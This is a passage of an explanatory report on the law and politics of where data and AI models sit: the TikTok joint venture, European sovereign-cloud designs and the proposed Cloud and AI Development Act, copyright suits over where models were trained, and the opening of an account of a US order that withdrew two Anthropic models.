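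Officials rejected the draft agreement, and the Justice Department gave the reasons in court in 2024. The draft let some categories of American data continue to go to China and let ByteDance keep developing the recommendation system there. The department also doubted that anyone could enforce the agreement. By ByteDance's count, the source code had two billion lines in 2022, and Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years, during which programmers would keep changing the code. The government said it did not trust ByteDance enough to rely on its good faith where compliance could not be verified.

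TikTok objected that officials had stopped negotiating seriously without telling it what was wrong with the draft. The government conceded that it had no specific evidence of China manipulating what Americans saw on the app, and based its argument on what ByteDance could be made to do in future. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in December 2024. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring a sale, relying on the risk to users' data and not on possible manipulation of the feed.

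### The joint venture of January 2026

A US law passed in April 2024 banned app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of its American business. A company counts as controlled if owners from a "foreign adversary" country such as China hold at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to their direction. The law also bans "cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" after the sale. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement, then approved the outline of a deal in September 2025.

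The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, began work on 22 January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake (an American investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company) each own 15%. ByteDance owns 19.9%, just below the legal limit. According to a memo that TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, sent to staff in December 2025, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would own 30.1%, which leaves 5% for other new investors. At least four of the seven directors had to be American, and Chew has one of the seats.

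In its launch announcement, the venture said it would protect American users' data in Oracle's cloud, decide which content to remove, and "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on that data. ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm. A Chinese official said in September 2025 that the deal involved licensing it and other intellectual property. Companies under ByteDance's control remained responsible for advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, and for keeping the American app compatible with TikTok elsewhere.

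Retraining means calculating the model's weights again from records of what American users watched, liked and skipped. How much this changes depends on the rest of the system. The New York Times obtained an internal TikTok document in 2021 that gave a simplified formula for ranking videos:

**score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)**

The P terms are the model's predictions of how likely the user is to do something, and E(playtime) is the predicted watch time. The V terms are the values the company puts on each result. Suppose the model gives video A a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and video B 10% and 5%. If likes and comments both have a value of 1 and the other terms are equal, A scores higher, by 0.21 to 0.15. If the company raises the value of a comment to 5, B scores higher, by 0.35 to 0.25, although the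 predictions are the same.

Retraining replaces the model's predictions but does not by itself change the values, or other code that promotes or hides particular videos. Anyone who can edit those has as much power over the feed as whoever trains the model. The announcement did not say whether retraining would start from ByteDance's existing weights. If it does, some of their earlier behaviour could survive. The announcement also did not say who would write future versions of the licensed code. If ByteDance's engineers write them, Oracle will have the same inspection problem that officials thought unmanageable in 2022. Before the deal closed, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned that a licence might leave ByteDance with influence over the algorithm.

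### Restricting access or changing the owner

| Arrangement | Who could read the data | Who could change the model | How an outsider would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Irish orders, had they taken effect | Staff outside China, subject to the GDPR | ByteDance | The regulator can demand records, but found out about the storage in China from TikTok |
| Project Texas | The American subsidiary and Oracle; ByteDance for some categories | ByteDance, with Oracle inspecting its code | Oracle's inspections and government oversight |
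| The joint venture | The venture and Oracle; possibly ByteDance's advertising and shopping companies | The venture, using technology licensed from ByteDance | Oracle's code reviews and outside security audits |

The Irish orders would have stopped a known group of people from reading the data, and the company's access logs would have provided a way to check compliance. But the orders covered only personal data, so ByteDance could still have decided how the European feed worked. They also left open whether ByteDance could train a model on European servers and send only the weights to China. EU data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The GDPR might therefore apply to the weights, depending on how easily someone could extract personal data from them.

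The American remedy goes further because it changes who gives the orders. On paper, no ByteDance manager can tell an engineer at the joint venture to copy a database or suppress a video. This improves on Project Texas, under which ByteDance still owned the subsidiary meant to restrain it. But the change is incomplete, and the companies have not published the full terms of the licence.

Ownership has not made the system easier for outsiders to check either. Within days of the launch, American users complained that TikTok was suppressing political videos, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. The venture blamed a power failure at a data centre. That explanation may well have been true, but users could not inspect the ranking code, and Oracle, which is responsible for reviewing that code, also hosts the service and owns part of it.

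Germany and Austria have also called for European owners to take over TikTok's EU business, citing the Chinese state's possible access to data (Constantin, 2026, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*). TikTok says the plan has no merit. A sale would deal with instructions from Beijing more directly than another Irish order could. But if the new owners licensed the algorithm from ByteDance, they would need their own way to check each update.

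## Sovereign clouds in Europe

As customers, European governments face a similar problem, because much of their administration runs on American clouds. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely changed since. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services, which promise to keep data, staff and sometimes ownership inside Europe. Buyers want protection from foreign orders to hand over their data and from foreign decisions to end the service. Fear of losing service grew in 2025 after two incidents involving Microsoft.

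### Two customers who lost Microsoft services

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official but said it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft did not make clear in its statement who had closed the account.

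In both accounts, Khan lost his Microsoft services after the sanctions. In one, Microsoft acted against its customer, while in the other the court may have removed Khan itself so that everyone else could keep using the services. Either way, an official in the Netherlands lost his email because of an American measure, and the Dutch government could not prevent it. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

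In the other case, Microsoft enforced its own rules. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Most of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company commissioned a review, which relied on Microsoft's business records, not the customer's files. On 25 September Microsoft said the review had supported parts of the reporting, and that it had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

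By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that it had transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If the report is right, the unit must have had a very fast connection, because copying 8,000 terabytes would take 74 days at 10 gigabits per second and about a week at 100. In December the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft over the data.

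The servers were in the Netherlands, but the Dutch government ordered neither the cut-off nor the move. Microsoft could end the service from abroad, and its customer could take a copy of the data elsewhere. Many Europeans who were alarmed by Khan's case approved of this cut-off, but Microsoft could cut off a European ministry in the same way.

### Four designs

A cloud depends on software called the control plane, which checks logins, starts and stops machines, and manages accounts. If it rejects a customer's login, the customer may lose access to files that are still intact in Frankfurt. How well a cloud can resist a cut-off therefore depends largely on who runs the control plane.

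| Design | Owner | Who can hold the encryption keys | Who supplies updates | If the American company cuts it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-residency promise, such as Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Microsoft | Microsoft, or the customer if it pays for and manages its own | Microsoft | The service would probably stop |
| Separately staffed subsidiary: AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German companies | AWS's key service in Europe, or the customer | AWS, through staff in the EU | It can run without a connection, but Amazon could order it to close |
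| American software with a European operator: Bleu and S3NS | Orange and Capgemini own Bleu; Thales has the majority of S3NS | The operator or the customer | Microsoft or Google, with checks by the operator | It keeps running but gets no new fixes |
| European provider, such as OVHcloud or STACKIT | European shareholders | The provider or the customer | The provider and its software suppliers | There is no American parent, but some American products could lose support |

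AI servers in all four designs depend mainly on chips from Nvidia and other American companies, whose most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

A promise to keep data in Europe still leaves the American company in charge of an otherwise ordinary service. Customers can hold their own encryption keys, but that doesn't keep the service running. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford survey by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), treats such promises as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies. That seems fair, since a company can lose in court. As a fallback of sorts, Microsoft said in April 2025 that it would keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a court forced it to suspend service.

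Amazon went further with the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026. It is physically and logically separate from Amazon's other data centres, has its own login and billing systems, and is operated only by EU residents. AWS says that its European staff have a copy of the source code and could run the cloud indefinitely without outside connections. The AWS technologist Mustafa Isik distinguishes "data sovereignty" (where data are and who can reach them) from "operational sovereignty", which includes surviving disruption, in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security.

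This protects well against a severed cable but less well against an instruction from Amazon's head office. Amazon owns the whole operation through German limited companies, and German law generally lets the shareholders of such a company instruct and replace its managers. The managers could refuse an order that broke European law, but they would have less reason to refuse one that was merely unwelcome in Europe, such as an order to close an account.

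Bleu and S3NS put a European company between the customer and the American supplier. Bleu runs Microsoft's software and S3NS runs Google's, both in French data centres. The French operators control administrative access. Meinhardt and colleagues say this arrangement creates a legal "shield" against CLOUD Act demands.

This protection is incomplete because Orange, Capgemini and Thales all do business in the United States, where a judge could try the reasoning that an Ontario court used against OVHcloud. Bleu and S3NS are separate companies, which should make it harder to show that a parent controls their customers' data, but their owners could still lose assets in the United States.

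If Microsoft or Google stopped sending updates, the French clouds could keep running the last version they had received. How long that version stayed safe would depend on when somebody found the next serious flaw.

European providers such as OVHcloud and STACKIT have no American parent company. The European Central Bank chose OVHcloud as the sovereign cloud for its digital euro project, according to the Stanford survey, and STACKIT belongs to the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. These providers still use some American software. For example, one of OVHcloud's most secure services runs on VMware, a product of the American company Broadcom.

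Customers with military or intelligence work can also buy an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to the supplier's global network and sometimes none to the internet. Google, Microsoft and AWS all sell them. Nobody can switch off such a system remotely if it is truly isolated, but Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of them are. The customer still needs someone to bring in updates.

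### What SecNumCloud requires

France's SecNumCloud qualification covers a cloud provider's ownership as well as its security. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI grants it to individual cloud services after an audit. Since 2022, its rules have required the provider to have its head office in the EU and to store and process customer data there. Non-EU shareholders may each hold no more than 24% of the provider, and no more than 39% together. Non-EU suppliers must have no technical means of obtaining customer data, and the provider must be able to operate the service without them.

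These rules exclude Amazon's German subsidiaries, whatever their staff or technology. They allow American software, which is why Google and Microsoft found French partners. S3NS received the qualification in December 2025, although Meinhardt and colleagues still described both S3NS and Bleu as pursuing it in July 2026. ANSSI accepts, in effect, that a service can be safe from foreign orders while a foreign company writes its code, but it does not certify that the service could keep running indefinitely without that company.

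### The Cloud and AI Development Act

Other EU countries have their own definitions of a sovereign cloud or none at all. The Commission proposed a common definition on 3 June 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* lists storing the most critical and sensitive data in Europe first among the Commission's aims. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four "Union assurance levels", for which location is only the entry requirement. The higher levels mostly concern who controls the company and its software.

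| Level | Who may control the provider | Main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, unless the controlling country requires early reports of software flaws | The company, its infrastructure and customer data are in the EU, unless the public body asks otherwise | The provider assesses itself |
| 2 | As for level 1 | Staff and technical support are also in the EU. A foreign owner must be unable to read data, disrupt the service or impose its country's sanctions | An independent auditor |
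| 3 | Owners from the EU, or from a country the Commission has approved | Staff are EU citizens, with security clearance where needed | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Owners from the EU only | No foreign company has effective control over the software, and the service has the highest grade of cybersecurity certificate | An independent auditor |

The level 1 condition about software flaws doesn't name any country. But since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws to the government within two days, so the condition would probably shut Chinese-controlled clouds out of most public contracts.

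An American provider could reach level 1 with a European subsidiary and data centres. Its support staff can work outside the EU, with safeguards. This permission is in some tension with the rule that customer data stay "exclusively within the Union", because Ireland's TikTok decision treated viewing data from abroad as a transfer. Providers would probably have to arrange remote support so that these staff never see customer data.

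Level 2 covers cases like Khan's. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its owner cannot force it to apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. It seems hard for a company to show this on paper while its parent is subject to American sanctions law. It might do so technically, by giving the parent no means of closing an account, but the parent could still pressure the subsidiary's managers. Whether the AWS European Sovereign Cloud qualifies may depend on whether auditors accept such arrangements. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that about a fifth of public-sector workloads are expected to need this level, and that American providers may have to ring-fence their European operations significantly.

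Level 2 also requires a European provider to separate itself legally, technically and organisationally from any subsidiary outside the EU. This separation would make orders like the Canadian one against OVHcloud harder to justify, but it would not prevent them.

For level 3, the Commission can approve a foreign country only if it meets six conditions:

- The EU has recognised its protection of personal data as adequate.
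- It has no powers over providers that conflict with the EU's rules on government access to non-personal data.
- It cannot compel a provider to disrupt service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise.
- It does not obstruct the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to EU clouds.
- It gives EU providers equivalent access to public contracts.

The United States would struggle with several of these. The EU's adequacy decision covers only American companies that sign up to a privacy framework, and the United States has the CLOUD Act, a large sanctions programme and export controls. Mondaq's article concludes that an American company acting alone cannot in practice reach level 3. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which look like better candidates, though British sanctions could also be an obstacle.

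Level 3 is the closest match for SecNumCloud, since both exclude American owners but permit American software. Bleu and S3NS might qualify for level 3 if they can handle all technical support without Microsoft or Google, because that level bars support by foreign-controlled companies. Auditors would also look for influence through "commercial links", not just shares. A French operator that cannot function for long without one American supplier might have to explain why this dependence does not give the supplier such influence.

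Both would probably fail at level 4. The European Commission defines effective control over software as including the ability to influence its technical development, security fixes and long-term survival, and Microsoft and Google have that ability over their own products. OVHcloud's VMware service would probably fail for the same reason. But the criteria don't cover hardware at any level, so a cloud that runs on Nvidia chips could still reach the top level.

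SecNumCloud would still matter if the proposal became law. Levels 2 to 4 require a European cybersecurity certificate, but the EU has failed for years to agree on a certification scheme for clouds. Until one exists, national schemes such as SecNumCloud would count instead.

#### Which buyers it would bind

Public bodies across the EU, and the EU's own institutions, would have to use services with at least level 1. Within a year of the law's entry into force, member states would have to identify public activities that matter for public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice and defence, and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. The European Commission expects most public services not to need the top levels, but it could overrule a country that chose a level it considered inappropriate. A body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so.

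A buyer can choose a service outside the recognised list if nothing on it is suitable, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Public undertakings in the utilities sector appear to be exempt from the purchasing rules, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Private companies in critical sectors may carry out the same assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory.

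A provider applies to the authority in the country of its main European establishment. Other countries then have 60 days to object, and the Commission settles disputes that the authorities cannot. After that, only the home authority can enforce the rules, although others may ask it to investigate. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland or Luxembourg, so small states could again supervise very large firms.

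The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November 2026, still listed the proposal as legislation in progress. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve it before it becomes law. With a year for the assessments and up to another for migration, some public bodies might not move until two years after the law took effect.

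Much of the argument will be about the levels. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, called the plan discriminatory on the day it came out (Peters 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The Commission relies on an exception in world trade rules that allows restrictions on public purchasing to protect public order. Eurosmart, which represents digital security companies, wants stricter rules, with level 3 closed to every foreign-controlled provider and no exceptions that let customer data leave the EU at levels 2 and 3 (Eurosmart 2026). Lawyers at Covington expect countries to assign different levels to similar work, and public authorities to delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need (Inside Global Tech 2026, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth*).

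### Running AI on a sovereign cloud

A French ministry that wants a language model to summarise its case files can keep the files, prompts and answers in France. Under the stronger sovereign cloud designs, no American employee should have routine access to them. But the ministry still has to build a model or obtain one from a developer.

If the model is proprietary, its developer decides whether the ministry may keep using it. Some developers, including OpenAI, offer to install a model in a customer's country, but Meinhardt and colleagues point out that customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. A local data centre also gives no right to the next version and does not guarantee access to the current one. For example, a US order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

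The ministry might want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the ministry's own documents. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and calculates a small correction to them:

**W′ = W + BA**

Here W is one of the model's grids of weights, and B and A are two much thinner grids that the training produces. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, B and A together contain 262,144, or 0.4% as many. The ministry could store its correction securely in Paris, but it is useless without W. If the developer withdraws the model, the ministry keeps its documents but has to repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

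Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 avoid this problem, because Moonshot AI cannot take back a copy that a French operator has downloaded. The ministry would then be using a Chinese model on American chips in a French data centre, but neither foreign supplier could suddenly stop the service. The ministry would still depend on foreign developers to publish better models.

The proposed Act would restrict AI training on data from European customers. From level 2 upwards, a provider could not let anyone use data generated by the service to train or fine-tune an AI system that a foreign company operates. Auditors would examine contracts, data-flow diagrams and records of how the data was used. Those checks depend partly on the provider's honesty, because it is difficult to prove from a finished model that it was not trained on particular records.

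The rules are less clear about AI models. The level 4 rules on foreign control cover software, which EU law defines as computer code. A model's weights are numbers that code reads, so lawyers could argue either way about whether an American or Chinese model would disqualify a service. If weights do not count as software, a ministry could use a cloud service at the highest level of sovereignty even though its most important component, the model, came from abroad.

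Meinhardt and colleagues found this pattern well beyond Europe. They examined the main sovereignty offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and concluded that these often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies selling them. Nvidia's "AI factories", ready-made data centres that local telecoms companies often run, had reached 25 countries by June 2026. These data centres can free a government from relying on American cloud companies, but switching to another chipmaker would mean rewriting a lot of code. The survey is selective and uses public information, so it is better evidence of how the deals are structured than of what would happen to customers if they were cut off.

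The survey also gives reasons to buy some of these products anyway. They keep government records in the country, and some have given local developers their first access to AI chips. It therefore advises governments to stop treating sovereignty as an end in itself and look for arrangements, such as using open-source AI, that widen their choices while preserving access to the best technology.

That seems right, provided the buyer knows which risk it is paying to reduce. A hospital worried about American warrants can gain a lot by holding the encryption keys to its stored records, while a ministry worried about sanctions needs an operator that the US government cannot easily instruct. Even a cloud that would slowly degrade without American updates gives its users time to move their files and find another supplier, which they would not have if their accounts were closed overnight.

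These services also cost more and are harder to run than ordinary clouds, and part of the money goes to the American supplier. A government that spends its budget on a partner-run cloud may have little left for the European software it would need after a cut-off.

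## Copyright claims that turned on where a model was trained

The location of a server can matter a great deal in copyright law, though it mattered little in the disputes over emails, TikTok data and sovereign clouds. Copyright consists of separate national rights. A photographer's British copyright, for example, covers copying in the United Kingdom but not in Texas. Training usually involves copying works into a data set, formatting them and processing them (Verfassungsblog, 2025), so a developer normally has to follow the copyright law of the country where it makes those copies.

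The rules for commercial developers differ widely:

| Where the developer copies the works | Rule for commercial training |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | It generally needs a licence, because the exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research |
| European Union | It may mine works it can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out |
| United States | It can plead "fair use", which courts decide case by case. Two lower courts accepted the defence in 2025 |
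| Japan | It may copy works for data analysis, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner |

A developer can rent chips in any of these places, and so has some choice about which rules apply. Chinese developers, for example, rent chips abroad to use ones that are restricted.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, a London company, in the High Court in London in January 2023. Getty said Stability had copied millions of Getty photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability replied that the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom. In December 2023 the judge, Joanna Smith, refused to dismiss the training claim before trial because the evidence on location conflicted and more might emerge.

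Getty Images accepted that it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained or developed Stable Diffusion in the UK, and it dropped its copyright claim over the training during the trial in June 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. That also ended a related claim about Getty's database. Getty gave up its copyright claim over the images that Stable Diffusion produced after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge later added wording to her order to make clear that she had not ruled on the training claim. It is therefore still undecided whether Stability's methods would have been legal in Britain.

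Stability's nationality made no difference. An American court can order Microsoft to retrieve emails from Dublin because it has power over the company. The High Court had similar power over Stability, but the copying did not infringe British copyright if it all happened abroad. English courts can hear claims under foreign copyright law against an English company, as the UK Supreme Court held in 2011, but Getty would then have had to win under the foreign rules. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where it will probably have to overcome a fair use defence.

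Remote access probably doesn't help a copyright owner either. If an engineer in London starts a training job on a cluster in Virginia, the copies of the photographs are in Virginia, so British law would probably not cover them, although Getty's withdrawal left the point untested. Data protection law gives a different result, since the Irish regulator treated reading European data from China as a transfer, wherever the server was.

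### Bringing the weights into Britain

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the supply of the finished model to British users. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company can infringe by importing an "infringing copy" or dealing in it commercially, if the company knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This rule stops a pirate publisher from printing books in a country with weak copyright law and shipping them to London.

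Getty wanted the judge to treat the weights like those books. Its argument had three steps:

1. The weights are an "article", even though a user downloads them and never handles a physical object.
2. Training Stable Diffusion in the UK would have involved unlawful copying.
3. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, and Stability infringed by supplying them in the UK.

In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, as Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But she rejected the claim that the model's weights were an infringing copy, because an infringing copy has to be a copy. On the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored Getty's photographs, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. An earlier English case had treated a games console's memory chip as an infringing copy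 while it briefly held a pirated game, but Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph even briefly. The copies were on the machines used for training, which Stability did not send to Britain.

Some arithmetic supports her view of the model. An early version of Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes, and its developers drew on a collection of roughly 2 billion images. That leaves

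**4 billion bytes ÷ 2 billion images = 2 bytes per image**

which is about enough for two letters of text. The average hides some exceptions, however. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to produce close copies of around a hundred training images, mostly pictures that appeared many times in the data. A model can thus memorise a few works while storing almost nothing of the rest.

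Getty did not base its case on such exceptions. It argues that a product can be an "infringing copy" without containing an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025). The purpose of the import rule supports this argument, since Stability gained from copying abroad that might have been illegal in Britain, but the rule's wording favours Stability because it is somewhat hard to call something a copy when it resembles no original.

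Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a developer that trained abroad could face liability for offering its model in Britain. A court would then have to decide whether the same training would have been illegal if done in the UK, a question Getty's withdrawal left open.

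Getty did win part of its trade mark claim. The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* notes that older versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with Getty's watermark. For that claim Getty had to show what the model produced for users in Britain, so it didn't matter where Stability had trained it.

### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs, including Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht", in response to simple prompts.

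OpenAI argued that its models did not store texts and had only learned patterns from the training data as a whole. A language model produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The probability that it will produce a particular text of *n* pieces is

**P(text) = P(piece 1) × P(piece 2 given piece 1) × … × P(piece n given all the earlier pieces)**

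If the model gives each correct piece a probability of 50%, its chance of producing 100 correct pieces in a row is less than one in a million trillion trillion. At 99% each, the chance is about 37%. A model that repeatedly recites a long lyric must therefore have weights that make almost every word of it highly likely.

The court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the weights contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that this was copying. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", so storing the words as probabilities still counted. The EU's data-mining exception did not apply, because the court thought it covered copies needed for analysis, and a memorised song goes beyond that. The answers also infringed copyright, and the court held OpenAI, not the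 users who typed the prompts, responsible for them. The judgment was open to appeal.

GEMA relied on what OpenAI's models contained and what they gave to users in Germany, so it did not need to prove where OpenAI had trained them. But German copyright is as territorial as British copyright. The finding about the models' answers has the clearest link to Germany, since the lyrics appeared on German screens. The finding about the weights is easier to attack on territorial grounds. A company that keeps every copy of its model in Virginia could argue that any copy of a song inside the weights is also in Virginia.

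The two judgments conflict less than they seem to. The model before Smith contained, on the evidence, no copies of the photographs, while the model before the Munich judges could repeat the songs. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) dispute the broader reasoning in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, an article that Google funded. They argue that training as such is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns rather than fixing protected expression. Their argument is plausible for most of a training set, but harder to maintain for a text that the model can repeat on request.

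### Like Company v Google

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of EU law binds German and Hungarian courts. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, says Google trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024.

Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini added a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, which the article had never mentioned, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. (Gemini put the volume at 1,000 cubic metres. Those dimensions give 1,875.)

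Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, asked at the hearing where the training took place and which law applied to it, according to *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026). In his opinion, published on 3 November 2026, he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because the publisher's right covers only "online use", which in his view does not include training. He added, for completeness, that the data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works. The court summarizes the opinion in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) and stresses that it does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

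Szpunar treated Gemini's answers differently. When someone asks a trained Gemini model about the news, it can search the web, fetch an article and write an answer from it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concludes that EU law can regulate this use without breaching the principle of territoriality. Google could infringe if Gemini gets around a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The dolphin summary probably does not meet the second condition, because publishers do not own the facts and Gemini made up several details.

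The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* suggests that under recent EU laws, including the one Like Company relies on, whether an online service operates in Europe depends on the audience it targets. On that approach, moving Gemini's servers out of Europe would not help Google as long as it offered the chatbot to Hungarians.

### The AI Act and training abroad

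The EU's AI Act of 2024 also tries to deal with foreign training directly. Article 53 requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting owners' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. Both duties also apply to open-weight models. They took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

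Recital 106, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act, states that the copyright duty in Article 53 applies wherever the copying behind a model happened, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by following lower standards elsewhere. Article 53 itself does not mention where training takes place. If the duty depended on location, a developer in Paris would have to exclude every newspaper that had opted out, while a competitor could train on those newspapers in Texas and sell the resulting model in Paris.

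João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objects that copyright law is territorial. *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (MLex, 2025) reports his view that the recital causes more confusion than clarity. A company that copied works only in Texas has broken no EU copyright rule, so it seems to comply already. Only the recital suggests otherwise, and the Court of Justice has long held that recitals are not binding and cannot override a law's articles.

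Defenders of the recital reply that the EU is setting a condition for selling in its market, not declaring copying in Texas illegal. The EU sets such conditions for other products too. For example, it bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, though it does not ban the testing itself in other countries. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that this sales ban could apply even when a company had done the tests abroad to satisfy foreign law, if it then used the results to show that the product was safe.

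The reply argues convincingly that the EU is allowed to regulate training done abroad, but less convincingly that it has done so. The cosmetics ban was in an article of the law, whereas the AI Act's clearest statement about foreign training is in a recital. Still, Article 53 requires companies to respect opt-outs, and this would achieve little if it exempted everyone who trains outside the EU, as most large developers do. A court could reasonably read the article as covering them for that reason.

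Even on the broader reading, Article 53 is not a substitute for copyright, because the Commission enforces it and any fine goes to the public budget. A photographer whose pictures a developer copied in Texas would still need a claim under American law, or evidence that the model reproduces the pictures in Europe.

### Rules on training and rules on supply

A law that regulates training applies only where training happens, and a developer can avoid it by renting machines elsewhere. The developer can then quickly copy the finished model back. A 4-gigabyte copy of Stable Diffusion takes about three seconds to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. Britain's licensing requirement may therefore push training out of the country without keeping the models away from British users. It has more effect on developers that cannot train abroad, for example because their data is not allowed to leave the country.

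A law on supplying models applies wherever the developer offers the model, so the developer cannot avoid it by moving the data centre. The Munich judgment, Szpunar's approach to chatbot answers and Article 53 all work this way, and British import law would too if Getty won its appeal. Such laws suit the government of a country with many users but few AI chips.

Copyright rules are harder to enforce when they concern what happened during training rather than what a model outputs. Anyone in Munich can check whether a chatbot reproduces song lyrics by asking it for them. But the European Commission cannot send inspectors to a data centre in Texas to see whether a developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs, so it relies on the company's documents and on tests of the finished model.

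A developer can also refuse to supply the market. In 2024 Meta did not license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to companies and individuals based in the EU, citing unpredictable European regulation. The licence mainly deterred European companies that wanted to use the model openly, since it could not physically stop anyone from downloading the weights elsewhere and sending a copy to Europe.

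## The US order that shut off two Anthropic models worldwide

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw two of them worldwide, including from customers whose prompts went to servers in Sweden. Meta, by contrast, chose to withhold some Llama models from Europe.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked risky requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in software.

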